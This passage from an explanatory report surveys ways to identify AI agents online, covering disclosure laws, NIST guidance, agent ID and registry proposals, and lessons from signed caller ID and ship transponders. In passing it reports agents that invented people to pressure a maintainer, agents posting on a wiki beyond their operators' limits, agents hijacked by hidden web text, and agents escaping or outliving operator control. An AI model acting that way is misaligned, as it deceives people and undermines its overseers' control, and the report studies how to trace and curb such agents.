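Existing disclosure laws mainly protect people from mistaking software for a human, so they do little for a site that wants to recognise agents.

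Article 50 of the EU's AI Act binds providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. If a system is intended to interact directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, though the Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed that summer, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. A purchase through Comet doesn't trigger the Article 50 duty, because the user knows that the Assistant is AI, and at Amazon's end it interacts with servers, not with people. An agent that chats with a shop's human staff might trigger the duty if its provider intended that use.

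The same article also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. This is closer to what a site needs, because a wiki could in principle check new posts for such a mark, although the mark would show only that AI wrote the text, not who ran the agent. The mark would not help at a checkout, where an agent mostly clicks. The Act exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether the OpenAI agents that ended up on DSEWiki fall under that exemption or count as real-world testing.

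California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids anyone to use a bot to deceive a person in California about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Users can avoid liability by clearly disclosing the bot. The law doesn't seem to cover the Assistant, which deceives no human, or the OpenAI agents on DSEWiki, which were not selling anything or campaigning. It probably wouldn't cover the agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer either, because that agent was trying to get the maintainer to accept code. The law also requires an intent to mislead, which is hard to show if nobody told the agent to lie.

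Amazon has imposed a stricter duty by contract. Since 4 March 2026, it has required sellers and outside developers who use agents on its systems to make sure the agents always identify themselves as automated and stop as soon as Amazon asks, according to Tome (2026), in *Why We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now*.

| Rule | Who must disclose | Who receives the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty on interaction | Providers of AI systems | People who deal with the system |
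| EU AI Act, duty to mark output | Providers of systems that generate content | Software that checks for the mark |
| California's bot law | Anyone who would otherwise use a bot to deceive people about a sale or a vote | The person the bot is dealing with |
| Amazon's business terms | Sellers and developers | Amazon |

Amazon's terms come closest to a general duty to identify agents to a site, but they bind only businesses that have agreed to them. An agent that hides can also break them without being noticed. Tome wants AI companies to adopt a common standard with verifiable identities and tamper-proof records, and suggests that businesses refuse agents that do not declare themselves. Refusing them would again shut out small operators and favour well-disguised agents.

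### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical guidance that is mostly voluntary but that companies widely follow. In February 2026 it released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked companies how they use agents, which standards they rely on, and how they could trace an agent's actions and prevent hidden instructions from hijacking it. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses.

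NIST's *Back to the Future*, the first post in a series based on those responses, criticises the common habit of giving an agent the user's own login. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. This supports Amazon's case for disclosure. Comet may keep the user's password on the user's computer, but Amazon still sees only the customer's identity and not the agent's.

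NIST acknowledges that its advice is easier to follow inside a company, which can issue an identity to every agent its employees use. A shop has little or no control over the agents its customers bring. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is exploring ways to give agents credentials tied to their users' identities, but this work is at an early stage. NIST also expects people to keep sharing their logins unless the secure method is just as easy. For Comet's users, staying logged in to Amazon and letting the Assistant take over takes no effort, so a new credential would have to work almost invisibly.

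The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the February paper used "AI". The centre has published a summary of the responses and is still seeking views on the project's scope, including whether to build a working demonstration. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

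In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) also issued guidance on agents that escape their operators' control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These organisations should restrict each agent's internet access (to a list of approved sites where possible), limit communication between agents to intended channels, and be able to shut agents down quickly. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

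The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that break its operator's limits, when neither the operator nor an attacker instructed it to. Unauthorised contact with outsiders can qualify, so the posts on DSEWiki probably would. The Assistant's shopping would not qualify, because the user asks for it and Perplexity allows it. Nor would the actions of an agent hijacked by a hidden message, because the agencies count an attacker's message as an instruction. A shop that loses money may not care which of these happened, and may be unable to tell.

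*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece published in TechRadar on 3 December, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair. The guidance does tell AI companies to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents and to coordinate with those affected, but it is voluntary. A reporting channel also helps only those who know which company to contact. The DSEWiki moderator, who apparently took the first posts for spam, would have had no reason to write to OpenAI.

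## Proposals for agent IDs and public registries

The DSEWiki moderator could have written to OpenAI if the posts had carried an ID that led to the company. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has worked out with co-authors how such IDs might function. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to an agent's actions, such as the requests it sends to a site. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) would give every running copy of an AI system its own ID. The 2025 paper on agent infrastructure by Chan and colleagues, which introduced identity binding, adds tools that would rely on IDs, including incident reports, certificates and ways to undo an agent's actions.

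### What an ID would contain

An identifier can show only that some AI agent is involved, or it can identify a particular agent. An identifier of the second kind can also link to an agent card, a file with background on that agent. The card described in *Visibility into AI Agents* could be far longer than the signature card proposed for Web Bot Auth.

| Subject | What the card might list |
|---|---|
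| The underlying system | Test results, earlier incidents, the models it is built from |
| This particular agent | Who or what started it, its goal, its tools and permissions, how long it will run, how easily people can supervise it |
| The people and companies involved | The user, the developers, the cloud host |

A shop that sells kettles has little use for most of the information an agent ID could contain, and collecting it intrudes on users' privacy. Chan and colleagues therefore want IDs to include more detail for riskier tasks.

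*IDs for AI Systems* proposes giving each instance of an AI system its own ID. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. Two instances of the same agent can behave very differently, for example if hidden text on a web page has hijacked one of them. With instance IDs, a shop could block the hijacked instance and report it to the operator while other customers' instances kept working.

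The operator would issue the ID. It would start with an identifier such as `exampleagent-3:52e0`, in which `exampleagent-3` stands for the system and `52e0` for the instance. The rest would be attributes or links to them. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or that it created.

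Operators would need rules for when an agent gets a new ID. If a user saves a session and reopens it a week later, Chan and colleagues would keep the old ID, because the agent's past incidents may still help predict its behaviour. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch would get its own ID and a link to the original. Operators can apply these rules only to connections they can see, so if a user pastes an old conversation into a new session, the new session gets a new ID with no link to the old one.

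The shop would receive the ID along with the agent's request. Auditors and regulators might get it later from the shop's records. Different readers could see different attributes. For example, the user's name might be available only to government authorities, or stay in the operator's database.

An ID is useful only if the shop can trust it. Encryption protects the ID from being altered on its way to the shop, and a digital signature exposes an ID forged in the operator's name. To stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the operator has to tie the ID to the particular message. A Web Bot Auth signature could do this if it covered both the ID and the content of the request. Even with these protections, the attributes listed in the ID may be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of its model GPT-4 without updating the system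 card from the first release.

### From a scam call to an account holder

Chan and colleagues use a phone scam to show how links between IDs could help investigators. Suppose a user at Alpha, an agent company, tells an agent to run the scam. The agent starts 40 sub-agents at another company, Beta, and they call people through a telephone service that requires IDs. One of the sub-agents has this ID (the names and numbers are invented):

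```
identifier:  beta-voice:7c19
operator:    Beta
parent:      alpha-agent:52e0
```

The investigation could then go as follows:

1. A victim tells the telephone service about a call at 14:05. The service's record of that call includes `beta-voice:7c19`.
2. The service informs the police, who ask Beta for its logs, with a warrant if necessary. The logs confirm the call and the parent's ID.
3. The police ask Alpha about `alpha-agent:52e0`. Alpha's records list all 40 sub-agents and the account that started the parent.
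4. Alpha and Beta stop the agents, and the police have an account holder to question.

Without the parent's ID, the police might treat the calls as 40 unrelated cases. Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. The account holder may be innocent, since a scammer could have stolen the account. They also concede that the police could probably have traced network addresses through internet providers instead, so the ID may only save time.

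The trail ends early if Beta doesn't issue IDs or the scammer runs the sub-agents at home. The telephone service could refuse any agent without an ID, but it would first have to recognise the caller as an agent.

Chan and colleagues doubt that someone harmed by an anonymous agent would have much information to report. They also expect agents to become good at writing convincing false reports, which could make the real ones hard to find. Requiring people to identify themselves when they file reports might help, but it would deter some genuine victims.

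### A registry built on security chips

Issuing an ID costs an operator almost nothing, so IDs alone do not prevent Sybil attacks. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying each identity to a piece of hardware to make extra identities expensive. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can use a private key without revealing it. The chip's manufacturer certifies the matching public key. In Drake's design, each TPM can only ever support one identity.

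A registrar, a company that enrols agents, checks the chip in several steps:

1. The agent sends the registrar the chip's certificate, and the registrar checks that a trusted manufacturer signed it.
2. The registrar sends a random secret encrypted so that only that chip can recover it. The chip uses the secret to authenticate its replies while it creates a signing key for the agent, which proves that the new key is inside the certified chip.
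3. The registrar computes a fingerprint, a short code, from the chip's certified key.
4. A central registry looks for the fingerprint in its index. If the chip already belongs to another identity, enrolment fails. Otherwise the registry issues a permanent identifier.

An identifier looks like `id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg`. Its 20 random letters are all consonants, so nobody has a reason to register thousands of identities hoping for one that spells a word.

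The system also accepts some USB security tokens and smart cards, again with one identity each. A ticket tout who wants 500 identities therefore needs 500 chips or tokens. If a token costs £40, that comes to £20,000, but the tout can reuse the tokens. If each identity lasts for ten concerts before ticket sellers ban it, the cost falls to £4 per identity per concert, which is little to pay for the chance to resell two tickets.

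Agents without such hardware can still enrol at lower tiers, down to a "declared" tier that needs only a key stored in software. The lower tiers do not limit how many identities someone can create. This affects agents on rented cloud machines, which often have only a virtual chip, because the cloud company can create as many virtual chips as it likes.

Drake divides roles the way the domain name system does. Competing registrars enrol agents and issue the credentials that agents present to sites, and an agent can change registrar without changing its identifier. A single registry operator keeps the central index, because one chip could obtain two identities if there were two independent registries. A governance authority accredits the registrars and decides which chip manufacturers to trust.

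The weak point is that a dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints for chips that don't exist. Drake acknowledges that the central index can't detect this, so a site that trusts the hardware tier is also trusting the registrar that vouched for the chip.

The registry might not have helped the DSEWiki moderator either, because the central record leaves out the operator's name and contact details, and a registrar may choose not to collect them. Drake wants the system to work even for agents that have no human operator. A site could recognise an agent that had misbehaved before but still not know who runs it.

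The October 2026 draft is one individual's experimental proposal. The IETF has not adopted it, and it expires on 30 April 2027. Drake runs the registrar 1id.com, a draft version of the registry, and both services that the draft lists as accepting its identities. The governance authority does not exist yet. The registrar is in beta and still uses an older chip check. The newer check described above has run only as a proof of concept on four chips.

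### Domain names or an industry list

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by a web address, so a registry could list domains. Drake objects that domain names expire and change owners. If ExampleAgent's operator forgot to renew agent.example, a stranger could buy the name and inherit its reputation.

Drake's May 2026 draft gave domains a larger role. It let any organisation with a domain run its own registry under that name, after publishing a file on the domain to prove control. Such a registry would have been easy to start, but every identity in it depended on that organisation staying in business, and the same chip could get a separate identity in each registry. The October version drops the option.

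A domain-based registry is far simpler to build than one that checks chips. It could confirm that an applicant controls a domain and record the entry in a public log, leaving others to judge the agent's behaviour. Most operators already have a domain. But like Web Bot Auth, such a registry would do almost nothing to stop Sybil attacks.

An industry group could ask for more, such as company documents, a deposit or a contact who answers complaints. Visa and Mastercard already keep lists of registered agents for payments. But a group funded by its members' fees may not check those members carefully. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often skipped the checks it claimed to make. In a 2009 study, Benjamin Edelman found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from certification.

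| Registry | Cost of another identity | Who an entry leads to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Little, or nothing for a subdomain | Whoever controls the domain, possibly anonymously | Names expire and change owners |
| Security chips | One chip or token | The same agent as before, but not necessarily a person | Registrars can lie about the hardware |
| Industry group | Whatever the group charges and checks | A person or company that the group has approved | The group may favour its members or skip checks |

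A poor choice of ID system could be hard to reverse once many sites depend on it. Chan and colleagues compare this risk to the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet providers use to tell each other where to send traffic. Providers could not verify these messages, so in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took the site offline worldwide. A version with verification exists, but providers have been slow to adopt it.

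### The AI Frontiers proposal

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers for registering agents. Their article appeared in August, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. They worry that the next attack might come from an operator who hides, or from an agent that keeps itself running with nobody in charge. The proposal came from a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies.

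Each agent would register with a third-party registry and name its principal, the person or company legally responsible for it. The registry would give the agent a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which reveals little to strangers but lets the registry find the principal. In existing login standards, "pairwise" means each site sees a different identifier, as with Cloudflare's Hashed User IDs.

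The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing its provider, the models it uses, their test results and what the principal has authorised it to do. A shop selling kettles could ignore this information or only confirm that the agent has an identifier. A bank could ask who the principal is before it opens an account. As in identity binding, a neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data.

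Hadfield and colleagues want the same system to cover agents that split, copy themselves or merge, whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Registering every short-lived copy separately seems impractical. It would probably be easier for an operator to register once and then issue instance IDs itself, as *IDs for AI Systems* suggests.

They also write that the scheme needs no new law and could start with standards that companies already use or are developing. That is plausible for a voluntary scheme among reputable companies. Police would find it harder to get a name from a registry in another country, since they would probably depend on that country's courts.

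### What governments have done

Most existing registration laws cover AI products rather than individual agents. Forkast, a news site, reports that China requires every public generative AI service to register, and that agents go through the same process. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary received clearance on 15 July 2026 for a system that combines Apple's models with Alibaba's and with Baidu's search. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and requires registration for high-risk systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including registration requirement enters into force*. Neither scheme would let a site find out who sent a particular agent.

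Estonia plans something much closer to an agent ID. In June 2026 it announced that every AI agent would get a "personal identification code" traceable to the person or company behind it. Prime Minister Kristen Michal wants people to be able to restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or spending up to a fixed amount. Gizmodo points out that Michal's announcement did not explain when the system would start, which agents it would cover or how the government would enforce it.

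Everhem's *Why China is Giving AI Agents Their Own Digital ID Cards* describes a Chinese framework of identity codes for agents. It calls registration mandatory, but it is a blog post, which is weak evidence of a legal duty. In the United States, the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST 12 months to write standards. According to the training company Enterprise DNA, government contractors would have to comply, but most private companies would have no immediate obligation. It also advises companies to start listing their agents now. Such a list helps a company track its own software, but it helps websites only if their owners can consult it.

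### Agents outside the system

Anyone can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to run, and use it on their own computer with no operator to issue an ID. *Visibility into AI Agents* points to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates, as an example of how to issue IDs to people who run their own agents. Such a service would help honest hobbyists use sites that require an ID, but it would help spammers just as much, because they could get hundreds of IDs automatically and for free.

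Requiring IDs everywhere would put much of the burden on hobbyists. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs and want services to stay open to agents without one, perhaps with lower rate limits. They would concentrate any requirement on large payments and on services that contact people. Drake keeps basic enrolment free, but a site may still require a hardware tier. Someone with a second-hand laptop could then have to buy a token, because a chip stays tied to its first identity even when the computer gets a new owner.

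Criminals can steal or borrow IDs too. Chan and colleagues think people will hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation, though that hardly deters someone who is paid enough. Drake's chips make it very hard to copy a key, but malware on the owner's computer can still make the chip sign. The owner may then have to prove that they did not send the agent.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Companies could record an agent's ID at every site it visits, much as they track people with cookies, and governments could force operators to reveal the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both risks and propose showing each reader only the information they need. The AI Frontiers proposal goes further by using pseudonymous identifiers. But no design fully avoids the conflict between privacy and reputation. An ID that changes with every session protects the user but also lets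 a bad agent start afresh, while a permanent one such as Drake's makes both the agent's misconduct and its owner's habits easy to track.

An agent built to steal or deceive will not register, so a site also has to decide how to treat agents with no entry. Suppose that on the platform with 10 million agent sessions a day, 100 of them rogue, 90 of the rogue sessions come from unregistered agents. If 60% of legitimate sessions come from registered agents, about 4 million come from unregistered ones, and only about 1 in 44,000 unregistered sessions is rogue. The average for all sessions is 1 in 100,000, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that an agent is rogue. If 99.9% of legitimate sessions came from registered agents, about 0.9% of unregistered sessions would be rogue. That might justify an extra check before a payment, but blocking all unregistered agents would still turn away more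 than 100 legitimate sessions for every rogue one.

These figures also assume that the platform knows which visitors are agents. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests asking for an ID from any visitor that fails a CAPTCHA-like test. That was a reasonable stopgap in 2024, but such tests no longer reliably separate agents from people.

### Who could make registration worthwhile

Sites can offer registered agents better service. A shop might let them skip CAPTCHAs or make more requests per minute, which would attract honest operators without excluding everyone else. But a small site has little to offer, and Chan and colleagues note that IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them. Operators will probably wait for large sites to accept the IDs, and those sites may wait for enough agents to carry them.

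Cloud hosts have more leverage because they rent out the machines. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests a host could ask customers who run agents on a large scale to prove they have adopted measures such as IDs. Nearly all of the DSEWiki edits came from Microsoft's cloud, so this rule could have applied to the agents there. OpenAI would presumably have registered and passed the check, and the posts might still have appeared, but the moderator would have had a company to contact. The rule would miss someone who runs a few agents at home. It would also give a handful of cloud companies, which already host much of the internet, a reason to watch their customers more closely.

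Chan and colleagues worry that strict requirements could push users towards a few approved operators, even when those operators serve them badly. For example, someone who needs an agent that works in a less common language might not find one on the approved list. As a milder alternative, courts could consider registration when deciding how far a user is liable for harm. That would give careful businesses a reason to register their agents without blocking a student's unregistered agent from ordinary websites.

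Payment firms may be best placed to act against rogue agents, since banks already have to check their customers' identities and can freeze accounts. Hadfield and colleagues discuss limiting the transactions that agents can make and freezing accounts linked to rogue ones. They warn that strict rules could drive agents to cryptocurrencies, where nobody checks identities and payments are hard to reverse. They suggest that AI companies train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly asks for it, but someone who runs an open-weight model could train that refusal away. Payment checks also don't stop agents that never spend money, such as the ones that filled DSEWiki with posts.

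## Signed caller ID and robocalls

Most schemes for identifying agents are too new to judge by results, but telephone carriers in the United States have had to sign calls since 2021 to address a similar problem. Caller ID used to be about as easy to fake as a user-agent string, and fraudsters "spoofed" it to make their calls seem to come from a bank or a neighbour. Many spoofed calls are robocalls, which use automatic dialling or a recorded or artificial voice. (Some robocalls, such as appointment reminders, are legal.) The signing system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards, one from the IETF and one from the telecoms industry.

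### How a carrier signs a call

The carrier that puts a call onto the network signs it, and the carrier that delivers the call checks the signature. Suppose a pharmacy phones a patient. The pharmacy's carrier attaches a signed record to the call, roughly like this (simplified, with invented values):

```
attestation:  A
from:         +1 603 555 0142
to:           +1 603 555 0199
time:         1796126400
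certificate:  https://certs.carrier.example/1
```

The patient's carrier fetches the certificate, which contains the signing carrier's public key, and checks the signature against the record. Anyone can publish a key in Web Bot Auth, but a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved companies. To qualify, the carrier must have an industry company code, a revenue form on file with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and an entry in an FCC database. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals for stricter rules, criticizes these requirements for not testing whether the carrier is a legitimate business.

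The attestation is the carrier's own grade for how much it knows about the caller.

| Level | Does the carrier know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | No |

An A means the carrier claims to know that the number is not spoofed. The pharmacy's calls should get an A if its carrier also issued its number. If another company issued the number, the carrier would normally give a B. The FCC proposes letting carriers in that situation rely on a delegate certificate, in which the company that issued the number confirms who may use it. A call from abroad typically gets a C from the carrier that brings it into the country.

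### Where the signature gets lost

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls as internet data, because older telephone equipment can't carry the signed record. If the pharmacy's call passes through an old switch, the signature is lost, even if the next carrier puts the call back onto a modern network. That carrier may sign the call again, but it doesn't know the pharmacy, so it can only give the call a C rating.

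TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls for carriers, reports that 86% of the traffic between the largest carriers carried signatures in 2024. Among other carriers the share fell by nearly 25% that year, and TNS says robocallers exploited those carriers' old circuits. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some carriers deliberately send calls through old equipment to remove signatures that would identify them. The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) describes proposals to close such loopholes.

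### Five years of results

Congress ordered call signing in the 2019 TRACED Act, and most large carriers had to comply by 30 June 2021. According to the FCC (2025), some small carriers had until June 2022 and others until June 2023. The FCC later extended the duty to carriers that bring in foreign calls and to some that relay calls for others. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that sets the system's policies, reports that more than 1,900 carriers now take part. Over 550 of them joined in 2025, after the FCC stopped carriers from signing with another company's certificate.

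Only 54.8% of calls arrive with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), though this is the highest share the company has recorded. TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects its data from hundreds of carriers that use its products, so the figures may not represent the whole country.

| Level | Share of all calls received | Share of calls at this level that were robocalls |
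|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The three levels add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus does not explain the gap.

A C call is nearly five times as likely as an A call to be a robocall, but A grades are so common that, by these figures, about 39% of the graded robocalls had an A. A carrier that blocked every C call would stop about 45% of the graded robocalls, but 92 of every 100 calls it blocked would not be robocalls.

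Some carriers give an A too easily. Carriers have little reason to be strict, because the customers they grade pay them for every call. The ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of their calls in August. The FCC also cites an American Bankers Association study of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B.

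A fraudster can also get an A even when the carrier grades the call correctly. TNS (2026) says criminals undermine trust in signed calls partly by using SIM boxes, which hold many mobile SIM cards. A call from such a box may come from a number that the mobile carrier really did issue, which justifies the A, but the signature doesn't cover what the caller says.

Signing has not ended illegal robocalls. Americans received just over 4.1 billion legal and illegal robocalls in June 2024, according to data from the call-blocking company YouMail cited by the FCC (2024). The total for the first half of 2024 was nearly 10% lower than a year earlier, but many things besides signing could explain the drop. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two telecoms trade groups, describe illegal robocalls as "persistently high". They note that the FCC decided in 2022 to judge STIR/SHAKEN by how well it authenticates caller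 ID. That is a fair test of the technology, but people who get scam calls will probably judge it by whether the calls stop.

### The calls that imitated President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved in the calls. The fake recording cost $150, according to a commissioner's statement from the FCC (2024).

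The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) reports that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, hired Voice Broadcasting, which used equipment belonging to Life Corp. Life's carrier, Lingo Telecom, put 3,978 of the calls onto the public network and gave them an A-level attestation. Lingo had relied on Life's assurance that Life was entitled to use the numbers. The FCC argued that the A made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

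Even a correct grade might not have stopped the calls. Lingo should have graded them B at most. TransNexus's 2026 figures show that more than 96% of calls graded B are not robocalls, so few carriers would block a call because of a B alone.

The signature was more useful after the calls. Every signature identifies the carrier that made it, so investigators could trace these calls to Lingo. They needed company records to link the calls to Life, Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. The FCC's staff worked with New Hampshire's attorney general and a task force from other states. Life answered a subpoena on 7 February, 17 days after the calls, and Kramer answered one on 20 March.

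Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed and about $251 for each call it signed, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). Lingo must now check its customers' identities against independent records, and may give a call an A grade only when it issued the number itself. The FCC also proposed a separate $6 million fine for Kramer (Cooley, *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations*, 2024). In 2026 the FCC proposed a standard penalty of $1,000 for each call with an improper grade. At that rate, Lingo would have owed almost $4 million.

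### What regulators added to signing

Carriers must also know their customers and keep them from making illegal calls. A related rule covers the other carriers they accept calls from. Both rules largely let carriers choose their methods, but the FCC now wants to specify what carriers must collect and verify.

Stricter checks would affect ordinary callers too. *shaken/stir* (Bode, 2026) reports that 16 groups oppose a plan to make carriers record each new or renewing customer's name, address, government ID number and a second phone number. They fear it would end anonymous phone use, which matters to people such as whistleblowers calling journalists. Low grades can also lead carriers to block legitimate calls. Convo, which relays sign-language video calls for deaf people, told the FCC that this might happen to its users, whose calls may get a C.

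The FCC's strongest tool is the Robocall Mitigation Database, which it opened in 2021. Every carrier must file a description of how it prevents illegal calls, and may accept calls directly only from other carriers in the database. If the FCC removes a carrier, that carrier loses access to the US network, except for emergency calls. The database now holds more than 11,000 filings, and the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports over 1,400 removals since January 2025.

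Most of those removals were for missing paperwork, including 1,203 in one August 2025 order. For ordinary defects, the FCC sends a warning, then an order giving the carrier 14 days to respond, and then removes the filing. For wilful violations, it skips the warning and allows 10 days. The FCC proposes to cut the 10 days to five and asks whether it should sometimes remove a filing without giving the carrier a chance to respond. A faster process would leave fraudsters less time to operate, but honest carriers would also have less time to correct mistakes, and their customers less time to find another company.

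Carriers removed from the database rarely lose their right to sign calls. STI-GA reports that in 2025 only seven carriers lost that right after the FCC deleted their filings, while 99 lost it for not paying fees and 99 for not supplying revenue data. STI-GA says it moved cautiously because some carriers had a second valid filing or quickly corrected the first. The FCC thinks STI-GA may be too forgiving, since STI-GA has never permanently expelled a carrier on its own initiative for false grades.

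Carriers that are caught can return under another name. The FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that shared its staff, IP addresses and customers and had already received cease-and-desist letters. The FCC also suspects that some people file for companies that don't really operate, to have a replacement ready. This is a Sybil attack that uses companies instead of cryptographic keys. One remedy under discussion is to require a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, which would make each new company more expensive. Another is to reject filings that resemble those of removed carriers, but the FCC acknowledges that honest companies may share an office or have similar names.

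Carriers also have to help with traceback. The Industry Traceback Group asks the carrier that delivered a suspicious call where it came from, then asks the previous carrier, and so on until it reaches the source. A signature speeds this up by identifying the carrier that signed the call. But traceback depends on carriers answering and on others acting on the results. According to the National Consumer Law Center, whose comments the FCC quotes, carriers kept accepting scam calls from SK Teleco even though they had learned from repeated tracebacks where the calls came from. The FCC removed SK Teleco in June 2026, after finding that it had not properly answered 16 tracebacks.

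Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the FCC also voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to US phone numbers.

### Which lessons apply to agents

AI companies, registrars and anchors could easily repeat Lingo's mistake with agents, since they may also take money from those they vouch for. A site should give their assurances little weight unless someone checks them and penalises false ones.

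Call signing has also spread slowly. Nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned despite a legal mandate, so a carrier that refused them all would cut off many ordinary callers. The FCC is only now proposing to bar carriers from accepting unsigned calls on modern networks. Signing is voluntary for AI agents, so site owners will probably have to deal with unsigned agents for much longer.

Some web services are partly like old telephone switches because they fetch pages for others without passing on a signature. The archive that OpenAI's agents used is one example. An operator could use such services to hide, as some carriers may do with old circuits. Otherwise, agents have a technical advantage over phone calls, because an operator can sign its own requests and modern web equipment can pass the signature on to the site.

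The phone system's enforcement is much harder to copy on the web. Phone calls to Americans have to pass through carriers that a US regulator can fine or cut off, including the carriers that bring in calls from abroad. But anyone with a server in any country can send requests to a website, and no authority can order every site to refuse them. Cloudflare can remove a bot from its directory, but sites that don't use Cloudflare will still admit it. The web also has no compulsory traceback. The DSEWiki moderator could have asked Microsoft who was renting the machines behind the posts, but Microsoft would not have had to answer without a legal order.

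Cloud hosts are probably the closest equivalent to phone carriers. Pressuring them would work best if most rogue agents came from a few hosts. Illegal calls are concentrated among a few carriers. ZipDX, a conference-call company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. Even if rogue agents were concentrated at first, they might not stay that way, because an operator could leave a strict host for a lax one.

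## Transponders on ships, aircraft and drones

Regulators make many ships, aircraft and drones identify themselves by radio because they cross open sea and air. A phone call, by contrast, passes through the network of a carrier that can sign or block it. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was designed to prevent collisions, and aircraft use Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Drones in the United States use Remote ID, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a digital licence plate.

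| | AIS (ships) | ADS-B (aircraft, US rules) | Remote ID (drones, US rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must broadcast | Passenger ships and larger cargo ships, by treaty. Rules for fishing vessels vary by country | Most aircraft in busy or high airspace | Drones that need registration, which excludes recreational ones of 250 grams or less |
| What they send | Identity, position, course and speed | Identity, position, altitude and speed | Serial number or session ID, and the positions of the drone and its pilot |
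| Does the system authenticate messages? | No | No | No |
| Who can receive them | Anyone in radio range, and satellites | Anyone in radio range, and satellites | Anyone nearby with a suitable phone |
| Lawful reasons for silence | Danger from pirates, or no duty to carry AIS | No electrical system, or a sensitive government flight | An approved flying site, or authorised research |
| Penalty for unlawful silence | Depends on the ship's flag and the waters it is in | A fine, or loss of the pilot's licence | A fine of up to $27,500, or loss of the pilot's licence |

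### Ships that satellites see and AIS does not

AIS shows only the ships that use it. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) used radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, to find the others. The study covered more than 15% of the ocean from 2017 to 2021, including the coastal waters where most industrial activity takes place. Neural networks found the vessels in the images, estimated their length and sorted them into fishing and non-fishing vessels. The team then compared these detections with 53 billion AIS positions and counted vessels without a match as "not publicly tracked".

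Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels had no match, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels, such as tankers and cargo ships. About 63,300 vessels were in the mapped area at any moment, slightly under half of them fishing vessels. That means roughly 21,000 fishing vessels and 9,000 others were untracked, far more than any coast guard could inspect.

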